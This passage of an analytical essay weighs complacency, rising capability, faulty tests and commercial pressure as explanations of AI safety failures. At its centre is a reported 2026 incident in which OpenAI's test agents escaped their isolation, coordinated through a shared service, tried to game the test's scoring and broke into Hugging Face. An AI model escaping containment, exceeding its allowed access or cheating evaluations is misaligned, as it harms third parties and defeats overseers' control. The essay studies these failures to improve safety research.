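By the test Barkett and colleagues proposed for such policies, the removal of the pledge looks more like a response to competition than a result of learning. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July, so anyone applying the test would have to compare the wording of each with events at the time.

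Grok's case also involved a weakened safeguard. The AI Index reports that the antisemitic posts appeared shortly after an update relaxed the chatbot's filters to allow more provocative answers. xAI apparently wanted a different style of chatbot, and it could have had that commercial aim without believing that the filters had become unnecessary.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests of their hacking skills. No person had told them to attack the company. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions, gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code.

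The attack followed about two months of smaller failures. The table summarises the account in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software service | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
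| 4–5 July | Overloaded the same service until it failed | Staff took it offline, closed the known security gaps and removed access |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again by a different route | OpenAI had restarted the hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | None until 19 July, when OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |

OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

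The sequence resembles normalization of deviance, especially the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. But OpenAI took the service offline in July and fixed it, so it had not simply got used to the damage. Staff treated the episode as a security fault in one piece of software, although the agents were also willing to look for another way out. According to OpenAI, the managers handling the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. Barkett and colleagues call this kind of failure structural secrecy, and it can happen even when nobody feels safe.

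The minor failures may also have helped cause the severe one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) retrospectively examined a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent. Training had rewarded this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to repeat it during the tests. If developers miss a warning sign during training, the hazard can therefore remain and the next model may also learn the behaviour.

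This differs from the pattern before many financial crises, when visible volatility falls. Here the rate of misbehaviour was rising, but OpenAI measured the rise only after the attack. If a manager heard of few problems, it would have been because monitoring was poor, however badly the agents were behaving.

### Faulty tests and a more capable model

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

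The test was partly to blame. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents also believed that the scoring included a check that OpenAI had not used, so much of the hacking could not have improved their scores. They were able to send the unauthorised messages because OpenAI had given them shared access to a service that did not keep their activity separate.

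OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. This increased exposure for a reason unrelated to any preceding period of calm. A company that feared its models' hacking skills would have had even more reason to run such a test, though also more reason to isolate it properly.

A less capable model in the same faulty test would probably have failed and stopped. The model that did most of the damage was an unusually persistent internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The mistakes in the test gave it a reason and an opportunity to break out, and its capability made the consequences so large.

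The attack could count as the end of the calm record or as another near miss. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and so does *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, which adds that it might be the last one we get. The term implies that something worse is possible. Dillon and Tinsley's work suggests asking whether a safeguard or luck limited the harm. Activity fell sharply when many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why so many ended then. OpenAI didn't detect the activity until a week later, so its safeguards deserve little credit for the drop.

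Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that they had noted every removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned changes. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which had reasons both for and against publishing it in full.

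### What changed afterwards

After the July outage, OpenAI took the damaged service offline and restarted the tests only two days later. The agents were back on the internet a day after that. After it discovered the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the main model involved and delayed its largest kind of reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. It also promised tighter isolation, less internet access and far more monitoring of agents' reasoning, and said it would slow the growth in capabilities when safeguards needed time to catch up.

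So a minor failure led to a repair, and a severe one led to a broader cut in exposure. A complacent company would behave this way after a shock. Similarly, a banking crisis is less likely soon after another one. But a company that had understood the danger all along might have done the same to satisfy regulators and customers. OpenAI also attributed the stricter controls partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra.

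Unattended agents continued to spread elsewhere despite caution after the attack. On 7 August, seventeen days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code for several subscription types. On 22 October, it said it would extend the default to most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic based its case for the change on its experiment and other tests rather than a lack of past accidents, and it still recommended human review for high-stakes changes. If its figures are right, each action became safer while the amount of unattended work grew. The net effect depends on how much more work agents do and how much damage the missed commands can cause.

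### Weighing the explanations

Some observers think accidents like the one in July would happen regardless of managers' attitudes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) lists the attack among other cases of agents leaving their test environments. The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that very complex technologies produce accidents even under flawless management.

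The essay's main comparison is with the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experimental program that spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The shock led to the first national computer emergency response team. The essay argues that society should treat such accidents as useful lessons. It also warns that the worldwide network of response teams took well over a decade to build, and that AI will not allow that much time.

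Perrow's theory explains how several small faults combined in July. It is less convincing as an argument that nothing could have prevented the attack. The attack grew out of tests launched from 7 July, so OpenAI could have avoided it by waiting until it understood why the agents had broken out before. Perrow also drew a different lesson from his theory, that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies.

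The table sets out what each explanation would lead one to expect, and the evidence that fits it best.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Best evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | People check the same system less after a quiet spell | Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on |
| Rising capability | New kinds of failure arrive with new models | One prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face |
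| Misconfigured tests | Failures cluster where the set-up is faulty | Unsolved tasks dominated the agents' messages |
| Commercial pressure | Safeguards change when rivals are moving ahead | Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge |
| Normal accident | Small faults combine in ways that nobody expected | A shared software service became a message board |

Capability and faulty tests best explain the attack itself, because direct evidence supports both. Complacency may help explain the decision to continue in June, but it is unknown whether the lack of harm so far reassured the staff, who may simply have thought the alert minor. Commercial pressure explains the change in Anthropic's policy better than calm does. The clearest sign that calm itself reduces care comes from users approving an agent's commands, where each decision usually puts only one project at risk.

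### Data that would separate them

After the attack, the research group METR, which employs two of the three investigators, called for independent inquiries into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these inquiries to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

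Inquiries of this kind would help to separate capability from faulty tests. They would be less useful for detecting complacency, because they start from a failure. To find out whether calm leads to risk-taking, researchers also need to know what developers did after quiet periods that ended without one. Each developer would have to keep a dated record of:

- exposure, such as the hours that agents work unattended, the systems they can reach and the share of their actions that nobody can undo;
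- near misses, with a note of whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm;
- every change to a safeguard, including its stated reason and the model in use at the time.

With such records, researchers could separate the effects of complacency from those of rising capability by comparing periods when the model stayed the same. They could also apply Barkett and colleagues' test for competition to every safeguard, not only to published policies. Failures concentrated in a few badly built tests would suggest that configuration was the cause.

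The record would also have to show how closely each developer was monitoring its agents. OpenAI is expanding its monitoring, so it will probably find more near misses even if its agents behave better. Publication creates another bias, because if only the more open developers report their near misses, they will look like the most dangerous ones. Wijk and colleagues admit they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

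Even a complete record would contain few severe failures for a long time. Ten developers reporting every quarter for five years would produce 200 observations. If a severe failure occurred in 2% of them, there would be four. The main regression in *Learning from History* used more than 2,000 country-years to find an effect of calm on banking crises. For AI, researchers could test much sooner whether quiet periods lead developers to widen access than whether severe failures follow, because access changes often.
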